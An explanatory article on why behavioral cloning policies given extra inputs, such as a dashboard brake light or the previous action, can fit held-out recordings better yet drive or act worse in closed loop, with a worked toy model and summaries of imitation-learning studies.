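# Why giving a behavioral cloning policy more observations can make it worse

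## What is behavioral cloning, and why should more inputs help it?

Behavioral cloning trains a program to act by having it learn, from recordings, to predict what an expert did in each situation. If two neural networks of the same design are trained on the same recordings, but one receives an additional input, that network can predict the expert better and still do the task worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, observed this in the video game Pong, where the network that also received its own previous action predicted unseen recordings more accurately but earned less reward when it played. They named the failure "causal misidentification", and many later papers call it causal confusion.

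De Haan and colleagues trace behavioral cloning to a 1964 system by Widrow and Smith, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control. Much of its appeal is that it avoids two problems. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), points out that engineers don't have to write down a numerical goal for the robot to maximize, which is hard to do well, and that the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error, which can be expensive or dangerous.

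### From recordings to a policy

Suppose the machine is a car. While a person drives it, a computer records the sensor readings and the driver's actions several times a second. The observation is what the sensors record at one moment, such as a camera image and perhaps the speed. The action is the steering angle and pedal positions at that moment. The long sequence of these pairs from one drive is a demonstration. The expert doesn't have to be human. De Haan and colleagues used programs that had already mastered the game, and Park and Levine wrote scripts that imitate the way people move a robot arm.

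A policy is a function that maps an observation to an action, now usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Behavioral cloning trains it with ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the steps. The program splits all the demonstrations into single observation-action pairs, shuffles them and draws a small batch. It computes the policy's output for each observation, measures how far that output is from the expert's action, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

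The loss measures how far the policy's prediction is from the driver's action. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted angle and the driver's. For a choice among a few actions, such as braking or not braking, the policy outputs a probability for each, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the driver took. If the driver braked, a policy that gave braking a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a policy that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

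Shuffling the pairs treats each one as independent of the others. Santana calls this a simplification, because consecutive moments of one drive closely resemble each other and each follows from the one before.

### Held-out loss and closed-loop performance

Developers keep some of the expert's recordings out of training and compute the loss on those, called the held-out loss, validation loss or offline loss. It shows whether the policy has learned something general or has only memorized its training data, and it is easy to compute because nobody has to put a car on the road. But a human was driving in every recording, so even if the policy's prediction for one frame is wrong, the next frame still comes from the human's driving.

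On the road, the policy's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next camera image. A policy runs in closed loop when its actions shape what it observes next. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes all physical interaction this way. (Roboticists also use "closed loop" more narrowly, for a policy that chooses a new action at every time step instead of committing to a sequence of several. Park and Levine use it in that sense.) Closed-loop performance is measured by results on the task, such as collisions, distance driven before a human has to take over, or points in a game.

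The held-out loss often predicts closed-loop performance poorly. Park and Levine trained policies for simulated robot arms on four versions of the same input that differed only in the numerical scale of some measurements. The losses were almost identical, but task performance differed substantially. In another experiment, they continued training long after the held-out loss had reached its minimum and begun to rise. The policy at the minimum performed substantially worse on the task than the policy at the end, so a developer who picked the policy with the lowest loss would have picked a poor one. Each of these comparisons averages only two training runs and was done in simulation, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

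### Why an extra input ought to help

A predictor that receives an extra input can always ignore it, so it can still reach any prediction error that was attainable before. If the new input carries further information about the expert's action, the predictor can reach a lower error.

Information theory puts this in one line. Write A for the expert's action, X for the original observation and N for the new input. The conditional entropy H(A|X) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once X is known. Under the logarithmic loss above, it is also the lowest average loss that any policy can reach from X alone. Then

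H(A|X,N) ≤ H(A|X),

and the two sides are equal only when N adds nothing about A that X did not already provide. The same holds for squared error: the best attainable error with both inputs is never larger than the best attainable error with one.

Suppose the driver brakes in half of the frames that show a car ahead, and the image gives no further clue. The best policy gives braking a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 on those frames. Now suppose the policy also gets a radar reading of whether the gap is closing. If the gap is closing in half of those frames, and the driver brakes in 90 percent of that half and 10 percent of the other half, the lowest attainable average loss falls to 0.33.

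Standard advice also favors more inputs. Santana suggests adding recent past observations, or using a network with a memory, when a single observation leaves out something relevant. For example, two successive images show how fast the car ahead is approaching, which one image cannot. This reasoning about missing information is sound, but history is also the kind of input most often implicated when a cloned policy gets worse.

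The derivation holds regardless of why N correlates with A. The radar reading, which gives the driver a reason to brake, lowers the conditional entropy, and so does a dashboard light that comes on because the driver pressed the brake pedal.

The inequality doesn't guarantee a working car, for two reasons. The first is that it concerns the best possible predictor, while real training uses limited data. An additional input gives the network more accidental patterns to fit, but overfitting of that kind should raise the held-out loss, and in the puzzling cases the held-out loss goes down. Park and Levine tested for overfitting more directly by generating fresh demonstrations in a simulator throughout training, so the supply of data was effectively unlimited. Policies that also received the 24 preceding time steps fitted the expert's actions better than policies that received only the present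 one, yet could still perform worse at the task. Park and Levine leave the cause open. The policy may be copying the previous action, or a larger input may offer more ways for conditions in use to differ from those in training.

### What acting changes

The second, more serious gap is that the entropies in the inequality are averages over the situations in the recordings, so they are informative about performance in use only if the situations in use have the same distribution. Gammelli and colleagues list this as a standard assumption of supervised learning. It is often reasonable for labeling photographs, because calling one picture a cat doesn't affect which picture comes next. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that, under this assumption, a low held-out error implies a low error in use.

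Acting breaks the assumption. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the problem in terms of two distributions. Let d_E be the distribution of situations that arise when the expert acts, and d_π the distribution that arises when the policy π acts. If ℓ(s,π) is the policy's loss in situation s, then

held-out loss ≈ average of ℓ(s,π) over s drawn from d_E,

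loss in use = average of ℓ(s,π) over s drawn from d_π.

Behavioral cloning minimizes the first quantity, but the passengers care about the second. Although the inequality still holds, it compares the best predictors for d_E, and these may be bad predictors for d_π. Adding an input also changes the policy, which changes d_π, so the cars with and without the extra input face different situations.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, while the correct action for each input stays the same. In driving, this difference tends to grow. The cloned car drifts a little toward the shoulder, where the human driver rarely went, so few recordings show how to steer back. The policy's next prediction is less reliable, and the car drifts further. Ross and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length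 of the drive.

One response is to collect data where the policy actually goes. Methods that do so are on-policy: they use situations that the learner's own actions bring about. Off-policy methods use only the expert's recordings, and behavioral cloning is the plainest of them. (Reinforcement learning researchers use the word a little more broadly. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to learning from data that any other policy or agent generated.)

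The best-known on-policy remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), introduced by Ross and colleagues. Like behavioral cloning, it starts by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, the program stores every state it reaches, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The program adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., and it beat cloning on both. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models. DAgger requires an expert to stay available throughout training, and a human driver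 cannot easily say how far they would turn the wheel while someone else is steering.

### Causes, nuisance variables and interventions

Covariate shift is a mismatch between distributions. De Haan and colleagues instead described the failure in terms of causal inference. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) borrow an everyday example of causal reasoning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Visits to the doctor correlate with illness, but staying away doesn't make anyone healthier.

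We can add a third variable to their example, buying tissues. Illness leads people to visit the doctor and to buy tissues. A causal graph represents such claims with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, one arrow goes from illness to the visit and another from illness to the tissues, but none connects the visit and the tissues, since neither influences the other. They still correlate because they share a cause, illness. A common cause of two variables is called a confounder.

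Suppose a program has to predict who will see a doctor, where the visit corresponds to the expert's action. Illness is a cause of that action. Buying tissues is a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the action in the records but does not influence it. A nuisance variable can be a very good predictor. Suppose 200 of 2,000 people are ill this week. Of the ill, 60 percent see a doctor and 80 percent buy tissues. Of the well, 5 percent see a doctor and 10 percent buy tissues. Within each group, buying tissues and seeing a doctor are independent. Then 105 of the 340 people who buy tissues see a doctor, or 31 percent, compared with 105 of the 1,660 who do not, or about 6 percent, so tissue purchases alone help predict who will visit.

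Then a charity hands tissues to all 2,000. The number of visits stays at 210, or 10.5 percent, because having tissues no longer reflects anyone's health. Setting a variable from outside like this, instead of observing its value, is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(). Here P(visit | tissues) is 0.31 and P(visit | do(tissues)) is 0.105. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the rest, so the arrow from illness to tissues disappears and the arrow from illness to the visit remains.

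Bareinboim and colleagues call the two kinds of question "seeing" and "doing", and they place supervised learning under seeing. Behavioral cloning belongs there too, because it estimates how the expert's actions are associated with the observations in the recordings. An input such as the tissues works well for this as long as the charity stays away.

In driving, the confounder is the immediate past. De Haan and colleagues draw causal arrows from the previous observation and the previous action to everything in the present observation. Things the driver ignores can therefore still correlate with the driver's next action. De Haan and colleagues use "confounder" for a past that the recordings contain, but Schulte and Poupart reserve the word for a common cause that the learner cannot observe.

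## How can a brake light on the dashboard teach a cloned driver not to brake?

De Haan and colleagues explain causal misidentification with an example of two neural networks that have the same design and learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A receives camera images of the windshield and dashboard, and model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low loss on the recordings, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and model A has learned to brake only when that light is on. The mask hides the light from model B, which instead brakes for the pedestrian in front of the car.

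De Haan and colleagues offer this example as an illustration, and they report no training run or road test for either car. Their experiments used video games and simulated control tasks, with the previous action as a stand-in for the light. The example has since become standard. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls it a classic case of causal confusion, and Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues retell it in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). Retelling it adds no evidence, but the mechanism is simple enough to check with a calculation.

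### How the light comes to predict the brake

The brake light turns on only after the driver has begun to brake. If the computer stores an image and then the driver's action at each step, the light in the image at time t reflects the action at time t−1. Schulte and Poupart leave out this delay and treat the light and the braking as practically simultaneous, so the probability of braking is close to 1 when the light is on and close to 0 when it is off. With the delay, the light predicts braking slightly less well, but still very well.

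In the causal graph of de Haan and colleagues, the previous observation and action influence every variable in the present observation, but only some of those variables influence the driver's next action. The pedestrian's position does, but the state of the brake light does not, so the light is a nuisance variable.

The correlation between the light and the brake runs backward in time and then forward again:

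light now ← braking a moment ago ← pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → braking now.

A pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the light comes on. A fraction of a second later, the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. Spencer and colleagues dispute de Haan and colleagues' use of "confounder" for the previous step, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* treats the hazard itself, here the pedestrian, as the confounder.

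If a mechanic disconnected the light from the pedal and wired it to a switch, flipping the switch would not change when the human driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues point out that this test would immediately show that the light is irrelevant. In the notation of interventions, P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake).

When the clone takes over, the light still shows whether the car braked a moment ago. But whether the car brakes for a pedestrian now depends on the clone's policy instead of the human's. If the clone fails to brake, the light stays off even with the pedestrian in full view.

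The light is a good predictor of braking, but that doesn't explain why a network would rely on it when the pedestrian is visible in the same image. Kaddour and colleagues note that the learner in this example sees everything the expert sees and lacks only the knowledge of which inputs matter. A network that recognized every pedestrian would not need the light, but real networks make errors, and recognizing a pedestrian in a street scene is much harder than checking whether a lamp is lit. A small model shows how much this difference in difficulty matters.

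### A toy model with a 95 percent camera

The model is an illustration with made-up numbers and comes from none of the papers. Time runs in steps. When the road is clear, a hazard appears at the next step with probability 0.01. When there is a hazard, it is gone at the next step with probability 0.09, so a hazard lasts about 11 steps on average. Over a long drive hazards must begin as often as they end, which means that

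0.01 × P(clear) = 0.09 × P(hazard),

and so a hazard is present in 10 percent of steps. The car's behavior has no effect on when hazards come and go.

The expert sees every hazard and brakes exactly when one is present. The light shows whether the car braked at the previous step. The clone detects hazards through a camera that reads "hazard" or "clear". The camera is right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent from step to step. The clone has no memory. It trains on unlimited recordings, so it learns the exact probability of braking for each combination of inputs, and then takes the more probable action.

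The clone that has only the camera does best by braking whenever the camera reports a hazard. Out of 1,000 recorded steps, 100 contain a hazard, and the camera reports 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 45 of the 900 clear steps. So 95 of its 140 alarms are real, or 68 percent, and the best prediction after an alarm is that the expert brakes. When the camera reads "clear", a hazard is present in only 5 of 860 steps. The clone is therefore wrong in 50 of the 1,000 steps, or 5 percent. Its closed-loop error is also 5 percent, because its actions affect neither the hazards nor the camera.

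Now add the light. If the light is off in a recording, the expert did not brake at the previous step, so there was no hazard then. One can be present now only if it has just appeared, which has a probability of 0.01. If the camera nevertheless reports a hazard, Bayes' rule gives

P(hazard | light off, camera reports hazard) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16.

About 84 percent of these alarms are false, so predicting that the expert does not brake gives the lowest error. If the light is on, there was a hazard one step ago, and it is still there with probability 0.91. The other two cases follow from the same calculation.

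| Light | Camera | Share of recorded steps | Chance of a hazard | Best prediction | Wrong predictions, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | clear | 84.7% | 0.05% | no brake | 0.045% |
| off | hazard | 5.3% | 16% | no brake | 0.855% |
| on | clear | 1.3% | 35% | no brake | 0.455% |
| on | hazard | 8.7% | 99.5% | brake | 0.045% |

The errors add up to 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent for the camera alone. The lowest attainable average logarithmic loss also drops, from 0.12 to 0.04. By either measure, a developer who looked only at held-out recordings would choose the clone with the light.

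That clone brakes only if the light is on and the camera reads "hazard". But in closed loop, the light comes on only if the clone itself has just braked. Once the light is off, the clone never brakes again, whatever the camera reads, so if a drive starts with the light off, the clone never brakes at all. If a human brakes for a hazard and then hands over control, the clone keeps braking until the camera first reads "clear", about six steps later on average, and misses every hazard after that.

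| | Camera only | Camera and light |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recordings | 5% | 1.4% |
| Hazard steps without braking, on recordings | 5% | 14% |
| Error in closed loop, once the light is off | 5% | 10% |
| Hazard steps without braking, in closed loop | 5% | 100% |
| Clear steps with needless braking, in closed loop | 5% | 0% |

The second row shows that even on the recordings, the clone with the light misses more hazard steps than the clone without it, mostly because it always brakes at least one step late. The overall error doesn't reveal this because the clone makes up for those misses by almost never braking on a clear road, and nine steps in ten are clear.

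### The clone's own inaction as evidence

The 16 percent is correct for the recordings, where a dark light means that an expert who sees every hazard saw none a moment ago. In closed loop, a dark light means only that the clone did not brake. This clone never brakes, so its light is always dark and carries no information about hazards. The chance that an alarm is real is then 68 percent, the same as for the clone with only a camera. The clone should therefore brake, but it doesn't because it still acts on the 16 percent.

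Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) describe the general form of this mistake in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. A cloned policy treats its own past actions as though the expert had chosen them. To infer the hidden situation from the history, it multiplies together the probabilities that the expert would have taken each past action in that situation. This is correct for the expert's history, but these factors should be left out for the clone's own history, because the clone chose its actions without knowing the situation. In the toy model, the expert always brakes for a hazard, so any past step where the clone didn't brake contributes a factor of zero and rules out a hazard that was already there. The clone therefore responds to an obstacle that has been in the road for ten steps as if it could only have just appeared.

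The latch is absolute here partly because the clone always takes the more probable action. A policy can instead draw its action at random from the predicted probabilities, so that a prediction of 16 percent leads to braking 16 percent of the time. On a hazard step with the light off, the camera gives the correct reading with probability 0.95, and the chance of braking is

0.95 × 0.161 + 0.05 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.15.

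This clone can still start to brake when the light is off, and does so on about 15 percent of those hazard steps. Once the light is on, it brakes on 96 percent of hazard steps. Over a long drive, it brakes on 59 percent of hazard steps but never brakes for about a third of hazards. A clone that also draws its actions at random but sees only the camera image brakes on 64 percent of hazard steps and never brakes for about 5 percent of hazards.

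The comparison is closer than before, and the randomizing clone with the light even makes fewer errors overall. In closed loop, it takes the wrong action in 5.7 percent of steps, compared with 7.1 percent for the one without the light, because the light prevents a lot of needless braking. Whether the light does harm in this variant depends on how much worse it is to hit something than to stop for nothing. For a car, hitting something is much worse, so the light fairly clearly does harm.

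Randomizing leaves the faulty inference in place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Without that knowledge, the model picks a box at random, as it should. But the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings, so the model then predicts with certainty that it has picked the right one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correct probability is still 50 percent, which the model would predict if it treated its own choice as an intervention.

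### What makes an input dangerous

If the dashboard light were replaced with a roadside sign that showed whether a hazard was present at the previous step, the sign would match the light at every step of the recordings. Training would therefore produce the same policy with the same held-out error. In closed loop, however, the sign would still show correctly whether a hazard had been present, and the clone would be wrong in 1.4 percent of steps, as on the recordings. The light is dangerous because it depends on the agent's own action. The recorded values don't reveal this difference, so telling the light from the harmless sign requires knowing how the car is wired or running a test that changes one of them.

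Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used about 5.5 million recorded frames to clone an expert program that flew a simulated quadrotor through computer-generated forests. The policy received camera images, a goal, measurements of the drone's motion, and the last velocity command the drone had received, which is the same kind of input as the brake light. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but in closed loop it completed none of 60 missions.

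Lee then took inputs from one recorded frame and put them into another. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second, while swapping the goal or the image of the forest changed it by only 0.01. In the expert's flights, each command differed from the one before by only about 0.02 meters per second, so repeating the last command matched the recordings almost perfectly. Removing the last command from the inputs didn't fix the problem, because the policy then copied the drone's measured velocity, which also follows from its earlier commands. The swaps are strong evidence of copying, though they come from a simulator and a single training run for each version. They don't reproduce the comparison between models A and B, because Lee found no version with fewer inputs that flew well.

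Copying the previous action predicts the recorded actions well only if actions tend to persist. If hazards in the toy model came and went at random from one step to the next, the previous step's braking would not help predict the current step's, and the best clone would ignore the brake light. In real driving, actions do tend to persist. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets only one step of that recording wrong, the switch from brake to throttle, but if it controlled the car, the car would never move.

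Wen and colleagues also looked for this persistence in clones of six simulated robots. Each clone received the current observation and the one before it, from which a network can often work out the previous action. The researchers measured how well a small network could predict the next action from the previous nine. In all six cases, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The clones with the largest increase in predictability tended to earn the least reward, though six tasks are too few to say much about the strength of that relationship. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

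For a network to prefer copying the previous action, persistence is not enough; the true cause must also be harder to read than the previous action. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that copying wins on the recordings when the share of steps at which the expert's action changes is smaller than the prediction error of the policy that would do the task best. In the toy model, the expert's action changes in 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018 of the steps, or 1.8 percent, while the clone that follows the camera has an error of 5 percent. With a sufficiently accurate camera, that clone would have a lower error than copying. Wen and colleagues concede that their argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might fit the recordings better than copying and also earn more reward. The toy model does have a policy that fits better, with an error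 of 1.4 percent, but it drives no better than pure copying.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how a network shifts its reliance as the true cause becomes harder to read. The policies controlled simulated robot arms and learned from human demonstrations, with artificial noise added to the recorded position of the object. People steer the arm toward the object, so the arm's own position also gives a clue to where the object is. Let s² be the variance of the noise and V the variance of the error in the guess that the policy makes from the arm alone. Malili found that the policy gives the object reading a weight of

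α = V / (V + s²)

and relies on the arm for the rest. On one task, 12 millimeters of noise reduced the weight to 0.23, which corresponds to a guess that is off by about 6.5 millimeters. With V fixed by one such measurement for each setup, the formula predicted ten further weights at other noise levels with an average error of 0.025.

The arm's position is a less extreme case than the brake light because it does contain information about the object while a person is steering. In closed loop the policy steers, so the arm's position reflects where the policy has been heading. Malili shifted the object reading by a constant amount throughout each attempt. If the arm had still provided an independent check, only the fraction α of the shift would have reached the arm's aim. In all 15 policies that passed the study's preliminary checks, a larger fraction reached it. Policies that gave the object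 reading less weight also completed the task less often.

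## Why does the held-out loss fall while the driving gets worse?

The held-out loss is an average over situations that the expert brought about, and in all of them the brake light agrees with what the expert has just done. A cloned driver soon meets situations where the light is misleading. In the toy model, if the clone misses the first frame of a hazard, the light is off while an obstacle is already in the road. No recording contains that combination, yet it accounts for 91 percent of the hazard steps that the clone meets when the light is off. Collecting more held-out recordings from the same expert would make the average more precise, but it would still leave out these situations.

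### Errors at the moment when the action should change

The recordings contain the first frame of each hazard, and the clone with the light gets all of those frames wrong, which accounts for 0.9 of its 1.4 percentage points of error. The clone with only a camera gets 5 percent of the same frames wrong. So the light adds about 0.9 points of error on first frames but removes about 4.5 points on the other frames, and the average error falls.

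If the clone fails to predict the start of braking in a recording, the error lasts one frame. The human brakes, the brake light comes on, and the clone's next prediction is usually right again. When the clone is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the error lasts as long as the hazard does.

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen and colleagues measured the same pattern in CARLA, a driving simulator. To find the frames where the expert's action changes, they trained a small network to predict each action from the expert's earlier actions alone, then selected the 10% of frames with the largest prediction errors. They compared three policies. The first received a camera image and the car's speed. The second also received the six preceding observations. The third received the same inputs as the second, but its training gave five times the weight to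 the frames where the action changes.

| Policy | Held-out loss, all frames (×100) | Frames where the action changes | Other frames | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation only | 1.46 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 42.7% |
| With history | 1.40 | 4.81 | 1.02 | 33.0% |
| With history, reweighted | 1.54 | 3.73 | 1.29 | 43.4% |

Adding history to the policy's input raised the loss by 14 percent on frames where the action changes and lowered it by 12 percent on the other frames. Those other frames make up nine tenths of the data, so the average loss fell, but the policy with the lowest average completed the fewest trips. The gap in completed trips is somewhat uncertain because each policy was trained only three times, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points for the first policy and 4.2 for the second.

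The expert in CARLA is a program, so Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in the situations their policies reached. In those situations, the policy with history had an error of 0.11 and the reweighted one 0.07, although the policy with history had the lower error on the recordings.

The average loss sometimes ranks policies correctly, as it did for all three when Wen and colleagues withheld the speed reading. The loss on the frames where the action changes ranked them correctly in both settings. A developer who checks the loss on those frames can therefore get some warning from recordings, although recordings still can't show how long a missed change will last.

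### How one mistake can cost the rest of the drive

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the gap between a clone's performance on recordings and its performance in use. In the analysis, a task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the clone picks a different action from the expert in an average fraction ε of the steps.

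Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation that the recordings cover. Over T steps, the chance that it makes a first mistake is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. Nothing in the assumptions limits its errors there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

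expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

Ross and colleagues restate this theorem and set a second one beside it, in which ε is the clone's error on the situations that the clone itself reaches. Then

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. (Spencer and colleagues print the first theorem with the error measured on the learner's own situations, which is the condition of the second.)

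The toy clone with the light has an error of ε = 0.014. With T = 50, the first bound allows 35 extra mistakes and the second allows 0.7. On-policy methods such as DAgger are designed to achieve the second bound, but the advantage depends on u. If one wrong turn ruins the rest of the drive even for an expert, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

The quadratic growth can really occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles the brake light. A predictor learns to produce the next item in a sequence from the previous correct item, but in use it receives its own previous output. If it errs with probability ε on the recordings, its expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length T can be

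T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For the same T and ε, this comes to 11.8 mistakes, compared with 0.7 on recordings. The formula fits a predictor with two possible outputs that, after one mistake, stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

Both theorems count an action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between braking and not braking, but a predicted steering angle almost never equals the human's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the situation can be worse for continuous actions, because the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where the effects of a small disturbance die out quickly. The result covers any method that learns only from expert recordings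 and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, unless the recordings are sufficiently spread out.

### What the bound leaves out

T²ε is a worst-case bound that depends on the inputs only through ε, so it is the same for a dangerous input and a harmless one if both give the same ε. In the toy model, the clone that makes more mistakes even has the lower bound. The camera-only clone has ε = 0.05, so its bound over 50 steps is 125 mistakes, more than the number of steps, but it makes 2.5 in closed loop. The clone with the brake light has a bound of 35 and makes about 5 mistakes once the light is off. If the roadside sign replaced the light, the bound would still be 35, but the clone would make only 0.7 mistakes.

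The figure of 0.7 errors for on-policy training assumes that the policy can keep its error rate at 0.014 in the situations its own driving produces. In the toy model, no deterministic policy that sees only the light and the camera reading can achieve that rate. The best one ignores the light and errs in 5 percent of steps, or 2.5 times in 50. On-policy labels would therefore prevent the failure, but the policy would still be less accurate than it was on the recordings.

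### How well the held-out loss predicts success

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested whether held-out loss predicts how well a low-cost robot arm can pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations and kept 25 others for validation. ACT predicts a sequence of actions directly. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. SmolVLA and π0.5 work similarly to Diffusion Policy but build on networks already trained on other data. Cowling then compared the held-out scores of 82 trained policies with their results in 930 attempts on the real arm.

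The scores included each policy's own training loss and its action error, the average distance between the actions it outputs and those the human took. The table gives rank correlations between held-out action error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with higher success.

| Policy | Observed correlation | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
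|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed from data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More demonstrations both reduce the error and improve the robot's performance, and this alone produces correlations about as strong as those in the first column. In the second column, which compares policies trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differs reliably from zero. This is partly due to noise, since most policies had only ten attempts on the arm, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate.

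Across the different kinds of policy, those with higher action error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90 at 200 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest action error but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. That comparison is not quite fair, because Cowling measured each policy's error over the number of steps it executes before planning again, which is 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow further into the future. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both use 50 steps, and at 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent.

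Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71 percent of the time and π0.5 73 percent. Across the SmolVLA policies, held-out action error was only weakly correlated with how often the arm started moving (−0.18), but strongly correlated with how often it succeeded once it had started (−0.81). These results come from one task in one laboratory, so the exact correlations may not hold for other robots.

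A policy's steering error on validation data can be only weakly related to how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering policies in CARLA and tested them in a town and weather absent from the training data. Among the better half of the policies, squared steering error on ordinary recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 in absolute value with the share of trips completed. Adding views from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right, to the validation data raised the correlation to 0.77. These views resemble what a car sees when it has strayed from the expert's path, so they brought the validation data closer to the situations the policies would get themselves into.

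Codevilla and colleagues also compared two policies with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the clearest fault of the policy that crashed was a brief, large steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

Later work has made held-out error a better predictor of success by choosing which moments to score. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to mark the segments of each held-out demonstration where precision decides the outcome, such as a grasp. Across 27 policies for simulated robot arms, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.61 over whole demonstrations and −0.78 over the marked segments. Two further adjustments, mainly smoothing the predictions as the robot would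 and allowing for small differences in timing, strengthened the correlation to −0.87. The advantage was less consistent on a real arm when different people had recorded the training and validation data, because the error then also reflected their personal styles.

This result supports the broader point that a uniform average can hide the few moments that matter, but it doesn't directly confirm the argument about first frames, because grasps and changes of action are different.

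### Which part of the mismatch comes from extra inputs?

None of the last three studies was designed to test an extra input, so a weak correlation in them is not evidence of causal misidentification. Codevilla and colleagues' policies received one image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The expert program controlled the throttle and brake throughout, so these policies couldn't get stuck by copying their own braking, but their prediction errors were still a poor guide to their driving.

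*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists several structural reasons besides the change in situations why scores on recordings can disagree with driving performance. A score on recordings often penalizes a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. It usually leaves out how other road users would react and whether the car breaks traffic rules. Driving performance also depends on details of the vehicle's controller or the simulator that the recordings may not contain.

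Changing how policies are scored, without changing what they observe, can make the score a much better predictor of driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results for eight driving methods on two benchmarks. The distance between planned and recorded paths had no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving (−0.36, p = 0.43), while a score that also included safety and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90. Eight methods is a small sample, however, and the better score still ranked some pairs in the wrong order.

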